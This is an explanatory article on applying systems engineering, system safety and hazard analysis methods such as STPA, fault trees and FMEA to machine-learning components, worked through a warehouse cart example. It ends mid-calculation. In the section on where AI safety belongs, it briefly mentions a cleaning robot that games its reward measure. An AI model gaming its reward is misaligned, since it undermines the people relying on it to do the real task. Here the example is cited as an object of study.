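# Extending systems engineering, system-of-systems engineering and software safety to AI systems

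## The engineering disciplines involved and how they fit together

Engineers use systems engineering, system safety and software safety to build aircraft, railways, weapons, medical devices and other machines whose failure can kill people. These disciplines developed around hardware that wears out and software that programmers write line by line. Many of these machines now also contain machine-learning components, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Some cars use them to find pedestrians in camera images, and some drones use them to detect obstacles. Engineers therefore need to know which of the older practices still work for systems with these components and which they have to replace.

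The existing engineering disciplines have a lot worth keeping. The US National Academies' *Engineering Safety-Critical Systems in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the 2022 fatality risk of commercial jet travel as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

### Hazards, mishaps and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from defence. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unintended event, or series of events, that results in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. For example, a driverless warehouse cart rolling towards a worker whom its sensors have missed is a hazard, and the cart hitting the worker is a mishap. Often the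 worker steps aside and no mishap occurs.

Severity is the size of the possible consequences. The Department of Defense sorts it into four categories, from Catastrophic (a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more, among other criteria) down to Negligible (at worst an injury that causes no missed workday, or a loss under $100,000). Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and a matrix rates each combination High, Serious, Medium or Low. A hazard that could kill someone is still rated Medium even when the probability is "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Only removing the hazard takes it off the matrix, so a hazard controlled by training, warnings or protective equipment never counts as "Eliminated".

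No system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. The National Academies committee considers a system safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates in that context, and notes that the same aircraft can face different thresholds in commercial and military use.

All of this, including any claim that the cart is safe, holds only inside an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system has to work. For the cart, these might be a dry, level floor, lit aisles, a top speed of two metres per second and adults on foot.

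### What each discipline does

Systems engineering is the broadest of the four disciplines. Systems engineers turn a stated capability, such as moving pallets without drivers, into a system that works in service, within the limits of technology, budget and schedule. They decide what the system must do and how to divide the job among its parts. They then produce requirements, an architecture and interface definitions for the people who will design each part.

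System safety is a specialism within that process. Its engineers examine the emerging design for hazards across hardware, software, operators and surroundings. They rate the risks, choose measures to remove or reduce them and check that the measures work. They record every hazard in a hazard tracking system, along with its risk, the measures taken, the proof that those measures work and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. They also produce a set of safety requirements, and the Department of Defense expects contractors to pass the applicable ones down to subcontractors, vendors and suppliers. An appointed authority must formally accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard.

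Software safety applies the same principles to hazards that software contributes to. Devoid and Middendorf's *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* (2024) repeats a point well understood in the field, that an error in code becomes dangerous when it leads to a command that moves something, but is not a hazard by itself. So software safety engineers take each hazard from the system list, identify which software functions could cause it or fail to prevent it, and decide how thoroughly the team must analyse and test those functions. They give the programmers requirements and report the evidence and any remaining risk to the system safety engineers.

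System-of-systems engineering is the level above all this. Suppose the cart shares its aisles with a contractor's forklifts and takes orders from a third company's dispatch service. Even if each system works properly alone, their interaction can cause a collision. Engineers at this level decide what each system's designers may assume about the others, write those assumptions into interface agreements, and pass the resulting limits to each owner. The standard's definition requires only that interdependent systems be connected to provide a capability. The hard cases are those in which nobody operates or manages the whole, a condition central to the systems engineer Mark Maier's well-known characteristics of systems of systems. Under the standard, engineers should re-evaluate how much control older software has when it joins a system of systems, since a function that was harmless in its original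 system may contribute to a mishap in the new one.

### The V-model

Engineers usually draw the order of work as a letter V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design, the team builds the parts at the bottom, and the right arm runs up through testing. Each level of testing sits opposite the requirement it checks.

For the cart, the requirement at the top of the left arm is "never strike a person". The cart moves at two metres per second and its brakes slow it by two metres per second every second, so it needs one metre to stop ($v^2/2a$). If it takes half a second to detect a person and command the brakes, the cart rolls another metre in that time. The detector must therefore be able to detect a person at least two metres ahead, and the designers specify three metres to leave a margin. Deriving a requirement on one component from a requirement on the whole cart in this way is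 called flow-down, and anyone can retrace the arithmetic. On the right arm, testers check the brakes and the detector separately, then the assembled cart, then the cart at work.

On the right arm of the V, the team verifies that it built the system as specified and validates that it specified the right system. Suppose the requirement is to detect "a standing adult at three metres", and the detector passes every trial with a standing adult. The system has passed verification. The cart then spends a week in a real warehouse, where it fails to stop for staff kneeling to reach the bottom shelves. It has failed validation because the requirement didn't cover kneeling people. The V exists largely to expose such errors early, because they cost far more to fix late.

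The National Academies committee notes two limits of the picture. Newer methods run development and operation as a continuous loop rather than a single descent and climb. Neither drawing represents people well, such as a passenger who accidentally blocks a sensor or an operator who loses track of what the machine is doing.

### Random and systematic failure

A random hardware failure, such as a brake spring breaking from fatigue, cannot be predicted individually, but a manufacturer that has tested thousands of springs can state how often they break. Duplication is a good defence against this kind of failure. If two springs fail independently and each has a one in ten thousand chance of breaking in a given year, the chance that both break in that year is about one in a hundred million.

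Now suppose a programmer mixed up feet and metres in the braking code. Every cart leaves the factory with the error and will fail whenever the faulty line affects braking. A second computer running the same code fails at the same moment. This is called systematic failure. It comes from a mistake in specification or design (or, for a learned component, in training) and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic.

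The failure probability of a piece of software is hard to estimate because it depends on whether an undiscovered mistake exists and how often operating conditions will trigger it, and the developers know neither. The Department of Defense calls the probability "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function and rules out basing it on historical data, because most software is specific to its application. The department's standard instead assigns each function a level of rigour, which is the depth and breadth of analysis and testing the team must do. A matrix sets the level based on the severity of the possible mishap and how much control the software has.

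A level of rigour relies on the expectation that a more thorough search leaves fewer errors, but it doesn't measure how many remain. There is decent reason to expect this for handwritten code, because a reviewer can compare a requirement with the lines that implement it.

### What a machine-learning component is

A machine-learning component consists of one or more trained models and the hardware, pre-processing and post-processing needed to run them. In the cart, it might be a small computer that scales each camera image, a neural network that scores it, and a threshold that turns the score into "person" or "no person".

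Developers train a network to recognise people instead of writing a rule for what a person looks like. They choose a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers and collect images labelled with the right answers. A training algorithm then changes the numbers step by step to reduce the "loss", a measure of the network's errors on those images. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even zero would not guarantee correct answers on new images. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the National Academies committee describes a 5 per cent error rate as excellent, and contrasts it with software standards that require critical subsystems to fail at rates below $10^{-9}$. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts wrong answers per image and such failure limits are normally set per hour of operation, but the gap is still far too wide for more training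 alone to close.

The deeper change is to the specification. A learned component has a set of training examples in place of a written functional specification, according to a second chapter, the National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) ask what such a component should then be verified against. Traditional verification compares a program with a statement of what it should output or how it should compute, but the developers of a learned model choose a data set and a training objective, and the model's behaviour follows from those.

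The National Academies chapter describes a classifier that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. If the bears in the training examples mostly stood in snow, then "snow" fitted the examples about as well as "bear" did, and in that sense the model met its specification.

The cart's V-model therefore stops working near the bottom. "Report a person at three metres" is still a good requirement that testers can check. But no chain of smaller requirements connects it to the individual numbers in the network, and a reviewer can't learn how the network detects people in aisles by reading the code that runs it.

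*Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum's article in an online handbook of systems engineering, treats the AI element as a subsystem and keeps the existing definitions of verification and validation. The new feature is that requirements about data may flow up from the AI subsystem to the system. Kroll and Berzins doubt that the traditional techniques carry over directly. This is compatible with Pullum's position, because their concern is how to carry out verification and validation, not how to define them. They also find that data-driven designs are harder to verify, but that this is partly offset because people can examine how the data were measured and what they leave out, which helps validation. Systems built from explicit rules offer plenty to verify against, but the assumptions behind the rules are easy to overlook.

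### Is a trained model deterministic?

Safety engineers often describe AI as nondeterministic. Devoid and Middendorf define a nondeterministic algorithm as one that can return different results for the same input, and attribute this property to AI in general. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, conference slides giving his personal views, Green (2023) quotes the cover letter to a draft revision of MIL-STD-882E. According to the letter, software hazard analysis had long rested on the "premise of deterministic software", which no longer held.

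For a large class of models this is a confusion. Once training stops and the numbers are fixed, an ordinary image classifier is a long list of multiplications and additions. Give it the same image twice and it returns the same answer twice, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. The probability lies in the inputs. Write $f$ for the fixed model, $y(x)$ for the right answer to input $x$, and $D$ for the mix of inputs that the operating domain supplies. The error rate is

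$$e = P_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y(x)\,]$$

or in words, the chance that the next input is one of those the model gets wrong.

The distinction affects how much redundancy helps. Suppose the cart's detector misses one image of a person in a thousand. If the misses were independent, running the detector three times on every image would cut them to one in a billion. But a fixed model repeats its first result on the second and third runs, and so does a copy on a second computer. Checking consecutive frames also helps less than independent checks would, because a kneeling worker looks much the same a tenth of a second later. These errors are systematic failures, even though engineers measure them statistically. The measured rate $e$ also depends on $D$, so changing the lighting or the workforce changes $e$ even when the model stays the same.

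Kroll and Berzins observe that a deterministic response to random inputs gives random outputs, and they would treat every model coupled to the real world, even a purely rule-based one, as having some random component. Developers can usually repeat a learned model's output, but they still have no way of knowing its answer to an input nobody has tried, which remains a practical worry.

Two kinds of model do differ from conventional software. Some sample their outputs. A language model, for example, typically draws each next word from a list of probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question, and a tester has to ask it many times. Others keep learning in service, so last month's test results describe an earlier version of the model. Green lists learning and changing during operation among the general challenges of AI systems, but this happens only where the designers have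 allowed it, and many deployed models do not change between releases.

### Where AI safety belongs

Devoid and Middendorf draw AI safety as a circle inside software safety, which lies inside system safety. But they argue that a software safety programme cannot simply absorb AI components, and warn that it will miss hazard sources that nobody deals with at the level of the AI component.

Their process begins with the whole programme. The team fixes the operating domain, secures a supply of training and test data from it and checks that the proposed model is expressive enough for the job. It then sets a level of rigour, which settles how deep the later work must go. Four analyses look for hazard sources:

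- a data analysis, covering where the training and test data came from, their quality and quantity, and any anomalies in them
- a model analysis, covering under- and overfitting (learning too little from the examples, or clinging to them too closely) and the model's response to hazardous and harmless inputs
- an operating-domain analysis, covering whether the data match the domain and whether limits stop the system from working outside it
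- an integration analysis, which they call qualitative system analysis, covering what the model is for and how its results reach safety-critical functions

A further assessment looks for wrong inputs and outputs that could lead to a mishap. Software engineers and AI specialists have to work together on it, since software engineers can judge whether a wrong answer matters and AI specialists can estimate how often it will occur. The remedies are mostly better data and guardrails (ordinary software controls that block outputs outside set limits). Engineers verify and validate these remedies, then send the remaining risk up to system safety, which reassesses or accepts it, rather than accepting it themselves at the AI or software level.

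The paper offers no worked case or measurements, so support for the process rests only on argument. The argument about data is much stronger than the one about nondeterminism, which does not hold for frozen models. A shortage of kneeling workers in the training images is a source of hazard before anyone writes code, and a software engineer with no training in statistics may not know how to look for such a shortage.

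Still, there are good reasons to keep the work inside software safety. MIL-STD-882E defines software to include computer data as well as instructions, so the definition already covers a trained network. A misclassification, like a bug, harms people only through what the rest of the system does with it. A single hazard record also lets one authority see every risk. The standard's foreword warns that remedies optimised for one discipline may create hazards in another, and a separate AI safety office could easily create hazards this way.

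The argument for treating machine learning and safety engineering as separate disciplines is that their engineers have different skills and habits. The National Academies committee judges that the accumulated techniques against systematic failure generally do not suit technologies that are not driven by specifications. Its most important finding is that machine-learning and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and it sees minimal interaction between the two groups. Green traces the term "AI safety" to computer science in 2010. The AI safety literature he cites deals with problems that software safety engineers have had little reason to study, such as a cleaning robot that games its reward measure.

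Some of the evidence suggests a third placement, directly under system safety. Green repeats Roel Dobbe's summary of lessons from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, including that reliable components do not make a safe system and that reliable software is not necessarily safe. Two of Devoid and Middendorf's own four analyses, operating domain and integration, are about the whole system, so they fit awkwardly into a circle drawn inside software.

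Official practice has not settled this question. Green found no AI guidance in MIL-STD-882E. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) of the Pentagon's engineering office reported that a joint working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and was still considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the lightly amended September 2023 edition as current. On balance, the nested arrangement looks right for accountability, provided that people who understand data do the nested work. Their place in the organisation matters less than whether their findings reach the common hazard record.

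### What flows down and what flows up

For the warehouse, the traffic between levels looks like this.

| Level | Sends down | Sends up |
|---|---|---|
| System of systems (carts, forklifts, dispatch) | Limits at shared interfaces, such as right of way and speed | Risks that no single owner can remove, to whoever has authority over the whole site |
| System (the cart) | Safety requirements and the operating domain | Remaining risk, and any limits on use that the other owners must know about |
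| Software | What the detector must report, how soon, and the level of rigour | Test evidence, causes of hazards, remaining risk |
| Machine-learning component | The amount and variety of data it needs | Error rates by condition, and requirements on data |
| Data | Nothing further | Gaps, labelling errors, conditions that nobody recorded |

Suppose the data team finds almost no images of kneeling workers. It reports the gap, and tests confirm that the detector often misses kneeling workers until they are a metre and a half away. The software safety engineers find no other function that would catch the error, so they refer the risk to the system safety engineers. Unlike the teams below them, the system safety engineers can change the cart's speed, and they halve it in the picking aisles. At one metre per second, the cart stops within three-quarters of a metre, including the half-second delay,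 so detecting a worker at a metre and a half is early enough. The engineers make the new limit a requirement for the control software and report it to the site, because the forklifts behind the cart will have to slow down too.

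## Finding the hazards of the whole system before specifying the AI

The data team discovered the problem with kneeling workers by chance, when it noticed a gap in its images. Hazard analysis is an organised search that makes such discoveries depend less on luck. Engineers begin by listing the harms they want to prevent and what the vehicle does, before anyone has chosen a model.

They work in this order because the consequence of a model's mistake depends on what the rest of the system is doing. Suppose the cart's vision model takes a kneeling worker for a pallet. While the cart is driving down an aisle, this does no harm, because the cart stops for pallets too. If the dispatch service has sent the cart to collect a pallet, the same mistake makes it drive its forks into the worker, even though the model's accuracy is the same. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) likewise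 argues that benchmark scores are necessary but do not establish that a system is safe.

Starting early also leaves simpler remedies available. A team that finds the hazard before it buys a camera can still put gates on the aisles, so that people and carts are never in an aisle together.

### Functional hazard analysis

Aircraft engineers search for hazards function by function, using functional hazard analysis (also called functional hazard assessment). *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method as identifying a system's functions, the ways each could fail and how severe each failure would be. The cart's functions include carrying a load along a route, picking up pallets, stopping for people and holding still when parked. For each function, the team asks what would happen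 if it were lost, wrong, early, late or unwanted. Here are the answers for "stop for a person in the path", with the cart moving at its full speed of two metres per second.

| Deviation | What the cart does | Worst credible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Drives on | Crushes a worker against the shelving | Catastrophic |
| Wrong | Places the worker in the next aisle and drives on | The same | Catastrophic |
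| Late | Notices the worker at 1.5 metres and hits them at 1.4 metres per second | Permanent damage to a leg | Critical |
| Unwanted | Brakes hard for nobody | Boxes slide off and break someone's foot | Marginal |
| Early | Stops ten metres away | Lost time | Negligible |

The speed in the "late" row is $\sqrt{2^2 - 2 \times 2 \times 0.5} \approx 1.4$, calculated from the cart's braking figures with half a metre left for braking after the reaction time.

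The table doesn't mention a neural network and would be the same if the cart used a laser scanner or had a human driver. The team can therefore settle the severities first and then pass them down to whatever is chosen to detect people. The table also rates the severity of false alarms, which matters because a team that looked only at missed people might tune the detector until it braked for shadows.

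The method's weakness is that it lists only the cart's own functions. It leaves out the person who restarts a stopped cart and the person who wrote the labelling instructions for the training images.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson has been developing System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004. It is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control of a system, whether or not a part breaks. Engineers carry it out in four steps.

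The analysis begins with losses and hazards. The cart's losses are an injured person, damaged goods and a warehouse that cannot ship its orders. Leveson defines a hazard slightly more narrowly than the Pentagon does. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. He likes it because it points designers to states they can rule out. Under this definition, the cart's main hazard is that it is moving while a person is closer than its stopping distance.

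Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The site manager sets speed limits. A floor supervisor clears stoppages from a tablet. The control software drives and brakes the cart, using information about people from the vision model.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. The team asks four questions about every command in the diagram. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same four questions to the software and human auditors around a frontier model. The answers for two of the cart's commands follow.

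| Question | Software: "brake" | Supervisor: "resume" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given? | No braking with a worker inside the stopping distance | Cart stays parked across a fire exit |
| Given when unsafe? | Hard braking under a tall load | Cart restarts with a worker kneeling in front of it |
| Too early, too late or out of order? | Braking starts at 1.5 metres | Cart restarts before a worker has finished strapping the load |
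| Too long, or stopped too soon? | Brake released when the worker drops out of view | Does not apply, because the command is a single tap |

In the last step, the team works out loss scenarios, which are the reasons a controller would do each of these things. In one scenario for the brake being released too soon, a worker steps in front of the cart and the cart stops. The worker then crouches below the camera's view to pick up a dropped box. The model correctly reports that the image contains no person, the software treats an empty image as an empty aisle, and the cart drives forward. Every component has met its specification, and a more accurate model would not have helped. The remedy is to require the control software, after stopping for a person, to keep the cart stopped until something confirms that the person has left the aisle.

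If the cart stops forty times a shift for loose plastic sheeting, the supervisor learns to tap "resume" without looking. False alarms, which the functional table rated Marginal, can therefore contribute to a death.

Functional hazard analysis would have given the team an entry for "moves when it should hold still", with a severity rating, but probably would not have revealed the crouching worker or the supervisor's habit. The team found both using STPA, but had to decide for itself which finding was worst. Neither method would necessarily have revealed that the training images lacked kneeling people. STPA also depends on the diagram, so a team that leaves out the night cleaner won't consider what happens when the cleaner unplugs a charging cart.

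### What learned functions add

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that the established methods still apply to autonomous systems but that engineers have to supplement them. They say that in complex surroundings, engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario. For the cart, four postures, three levels of light, two floor conditions and five kinds of location already make 120 combinations, without counting differences in clothing. The list of scenarios now includes "kneeling, dim, dry, bottom shelf". McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the open problem is knowing when there are enough scenarios.

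They also split the search into two analyses. The first uses a modified hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for errors in the machine's picture of the world. In a HAZOP, a team takes each quantity or signal in a design and uses prompts such as "more", "less" or "none" to imagine how it could deviate. The second analysis looks for decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect, such as taking a blind corner at full speed.

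Some causes of hazards are in the data and labels. The team can find them by including the developers in the control structure. For example, if the person in charge of labelling tells the labellers to skip anyone more than half hidden, that instruction is a control action, and it is unsafe when workers spend much of the day half hidden behind shelves. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extended version of STPA that covers the development process and the inner functions of the learned component. In the paper's own comparison, plain STPA identified only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA did, but DeepSTPA took longer and was more complicated. DeepSTPA was almost certain to find more, a point more or less conceded in the paper, because analysts who model more control actions will find more unsafe ones.

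Misplaced trust is another cause, and it can contribute to an accident even when the system has not failed in the usual sense, as a fatal crash in 2016 shows. A Tesla Model S on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. As Dobbe recounts, the US accident investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers, but also found that the car's design allowed its driver to disengage for long periods. The system could not identify a crossing lorry because Tesla had not designed it to, so a search for broken parts would have missed the problem. Dobbe concludes that the designers should either have made such a predictable scenario detectable or have confined the system to places where its errors could not create a hazard.

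### Fault trees and FMEA on the same cart

Most safety engineers learned their trade on two older methods. A fault tree starts with an accident and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR until it reaches basic events. Suppose the team adds a laser scanner that can also trigger the brakes. Write $W$ for a worker in the path, $B$ for a brake failure, $M$ for a miss by the vision model and $S$ for a miss by the scanner. Then

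$$\text{strike} = W \land \big(B \lor (M \land S)\big)$$

The smallest combinations that cause a strike are $\{W, B\}$ and $\{W, M, S\}$. If a worker is in the path, a broken brake alone is enough to cause a strike, and the team can see this without knowing anything about neural networks. Fault trees still work well for this purpose.

They work less well for $M$. A tree treats it as a basic event, like a snapped spring, but a model that misses one person in a thousand on average may miss half of those who are kneeling. If the kneeling worker is also behind plastic film that scatters the laser, $M$ and $S$ happen together, and multiplying their average rates when setting numerical requirements greatly underestimates how often this happens. The crouching worker does not appear in the tree, because there was nobody in the image for the model to miss. An engineer could add a branch for this case,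 but only after thinking of it.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The team lists each component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. They score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. FMEA works well for the camera, whose lens can fog, cable can break or image can freeze. If the image freezes while the aisle is empty, the software keeps processing that image even when the aisle is no longer empty.

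McDermid and colleagues extend FMEA, a bottom-up method, to the model's misclassifications and missed objects. The "effects" column works well for these failures, but the "causes" column is harder to fill because no finite list covers the inputs that could make a model miss a person.

The scoring can mislead on any system. With made-up but reasonable scores, a needless stop might get $4 \times 8 \times 2 = 64$ and rank above a fatigued brake spring, which could kill someone but gets $10 \times 2 \times 3 = 60$.

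### Leveson's argument and the case against STPA

STPA builds on Leveson's point that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe. Her first lesson in Dobbe's list goes further: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." The crouching worker example shows why reliability is not sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because a poor detector does no harm in an aisle where a locked gate keeps people out.

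Dobbe applies this to AI by treating the AI system as a controller, possibly working alongside people. The controller must have a goal that includes the safety limits, the ability to affect the situation, enough feedback to know what is happening, and an adequate model of the process it controls. The cart did not have enough feedback when the worker crouched.

His largest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, relying partly on a risk classification system. Dobbe argues that all four conditions were missing, and that the process model should have included what a false accusation does to a family. His reading is persuasive, but he made it after the scandal, so it doesn't show that analysts using STPA would have caught the problem in advance.

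Critics can fairly object that STPA produces a long, unranked list and gives analysts no way to show that it is complete. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that the method does not focus on reliability, failures or the likelihood of risk. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially. Thirty control actions give 120 cells to fill, and each cell may need a separate answer for every context.

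Dobbe comes closest to a reply in citing Leveson's third lesson, that probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk. He adds that training can only make wrong outputs less likely, so engineers should expect the model to fail and focus on checking the safeguards around it. Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations that do rely on probabilities for multiplying together low failure probabilities they have merely assumed and then ignoring the risk. On completeness, Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that nobody can verify before deployment that a safety analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm. If so, the objection about completeness applies equally to fault trees and FMEA.

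The reply seems right about probabilities and completeness, but it does not address priorities. A team with 120 findings and money to fix twenty has to choose which to fix, whether or not it can estimate likelihoods. Functional hazard analysis helps because engineers can match each unsafe control action to a row in the functional table and use that row's severity rating. They would still have to allow for cases like the supervisor's tap, where a Marginal row leads to a Catastrophic one.

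### How the methods compare in practice

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested three of these methods on conventional systems. They split 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance).

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
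|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety requirements ("recall") | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA performed best, though by less than the table suggests. The three recall figures add up to one, so they are shares of all the requirements the groups wrote down, not of an independent list of correct ones. The STPA groups also worked 23 per cent longer than the FMEA groups to produce 36 per cent more requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues used an aircraft wheel brake to compare STPA with the civil aviation process that includes functional hazard analysis. STPA found hazards that the aviation process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Leveson invented STPA, so a comparison by someone else would be stronger evidence.

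In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system used by artists. They gathered information from 15 artists and 8 industry experts, and the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage. They identified 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA at the data-processing stage, and 14 and 16 respectively when they looked at how the model fitted into a product.

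The counts are not very informative, but the findings differed. Both methods revealed that a language filter might delete newly coined English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed coordination problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The authors call the work illustrative, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. One person also led both analyses, so ideas could have passed from one to the other. The case for adding STPA to AI projects therefore rests more on worked examples like these than on measurement.

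### Language models as hazard analysts

Filling in 120 cells is tedious, and engineers have begun giving the job to language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions. For *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool in which ordinary code creates a slot for every controller, command and STPA question, and the language model must fill the slot or justify leaving it empty. They ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. On average, GPT-4o listed the fewest unsafe control actions per system, at 45, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed the most, at 183.

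These numbers measure volume rather than quality. The slots stop a model from skipping a question, but the code creates them from a control structure that the model also writes. If the model leaves a supervisor out of that structure, the code creates no slots for that supervisor.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured quality more directly. They collected 3,000 hazard assessments that certified engineers had made for real car projects, all for one malfunction, the car driving forward unexpectedly. They had nine language models describe each hazardous event, then rate how severe it was, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. A lookup table converts the three ratings into a safety level, either "no special measures" or a grade from A to D, with D the strictest.

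The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1 on the safety level, with every level counted equally. A few crude rules, such as "any pedestrian means the highest severity", scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of level A to C cases that they wrongly dismissed as needing no special measures, a dangerous error, from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent.

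Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but rate risk badly. Some caution may be warranted about the descriptions too. The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, but their best score on the causal chain of the hazardous event was 0.200 out of 1. The marking may partly explain this low score, since it compares each answer with an expert's text. In one printed example, the expert mentions a downhill road that does not appear in the accompanying scenario summary.

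Models that learn from past accidents have a different limitation. Mascia and colleagues generate aviation scenarios from NASA's collection of incident reports and judge each scenario's realism by its similarity to the nearest real report. This is reasonable for prompting an analyst's memory, but it gives higher scores to accidents that resemble earlier ones.

A draft's effect on the human analyst may matter more than its quality. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced. Experts can at least correct what is in a draft, but he worries that engineers who read a model's draft first will search only within its framing. He estimates that they would spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking what the model wrote and the rest looking for what it had missed. He extrapolated this figure from research on automation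 bias and ran no experiment, but the mechanism is believable. A tidy draft about sensor faults and collisions would look thorough to the cart's engineers, and they might never consider the supervisor's tablet.

Siddique's analysis supports having engineers work before they see the model's output. They can finish their own analysis and then ask the model to look for gaps, or they and the model can work separately and a lead analyst can merge the results. Both approaches take longer than editing the model's draft, and he expects managers who have watched a model produce a draft in minutes to resist allowing the extra time.

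## Finding hazards that arise between independently run systems

The cart's engineers can rewrite its software when they find that it releases the brake too soon, but they can't change the contractor's forklifts or the dispatch service, whose owners have their own customers, budgets and release dates. Some hazards exist only because all three operate in the same building, and somebody has to find those hazards and get them fixed.

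### What counts as a system of systems

SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in an online handbook of systems engineering, lists five characteristics that Maier proposed. In the warehouse they look like this:

- Operational independence: each system is useful alone. The forklifts could still move pallets if the carts disappeared.
- Managerial independence: each owner runs its system for its own purposes. The contractor decides when to service and update its forklifts.
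- Geographic distribution: the systems are apart and mostly exchange information. The dispatch service runs on servers in another city.
- Emergent behaviour: the whole does things that no part does alone, such as filling an order in ten minutes or jamming an aisle.
- Evolutionary development: the whole is never finished, because systems join, leave and change.

The only essential features of a system of systems are the operational and managerial independence of its components. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) counts an air-defence network as a system of systems if its radars and missile batteries can and do operate independently, whether the network covers hundreds of square miles or fits on one ship. A missile doesn't qualify, however complicated it is, because its motor and sensor have no separate owners or uses.

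Engineers sort systems of systems into four types by how much central authority there is.

| Type | Who is in charge | Example | How a safety limit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager, whom the parts normally obey | Most air-defence networks | By order |
| Acknowledged | A manager with a budget and shared goals, but each owner controls its own system | The warehouse, if a site manager coordinates the three companies | By negotiation with each owner |
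| Collaborative | Participants who agree on a purpose but cannot compel each other | The Internet | By a voluntary standard, with exclusion for those who break it |
| Virtual | Nobody, and there is no agreed purpose | A national economy | By law or incentives, or by each owner's own precautions |

Maier described three of these types. Engineers later added a fourth, "acknowledged", and the international standard on the subject, ISO (2019), includes all four. Real cases often mix types or move between them. The Internet, for example, began as a directed system under a US defence research agency.

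Mistaking the type of a system of systems is dangerous because people who overestimate their authority don't build a substitute for the authority they lack. Maier's example is the International Space Station, which could not stay in orbit without one Russian component. NASA was responsible for integration but had limited influence over whether the Russian space agency delivered that component on time, or at all. A warehouse manager makes the same mistake by emailing the forklift contractor a new speed limit and recording the hazard as controlled, without the authority to enforce the limit.

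### Agreements in place of requirements

Requirements flow-down works only where someone can impose requirements on the level below. Where no one can, interface agreements have to take its place, so they must record both what each side guarantees and what it assumes about the other. An assumption that no one has guaranteed is a gap, and the systems' owners can look for such gaps before operation begins.

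Suppose a forklift follows a cart down the main aisle, both at two metres per second. The cart brakes at $a_c = 2$ metres per second squared. The forklift driver takes a second to react, and a loaded forklift brakes at only $a_f = 1$. The forklift therefore needs a gap of at least

$$g = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a_f} - \frac{v^2}{2a_c} = 2 + 2 - 1 = 3 \text{ metres}$$

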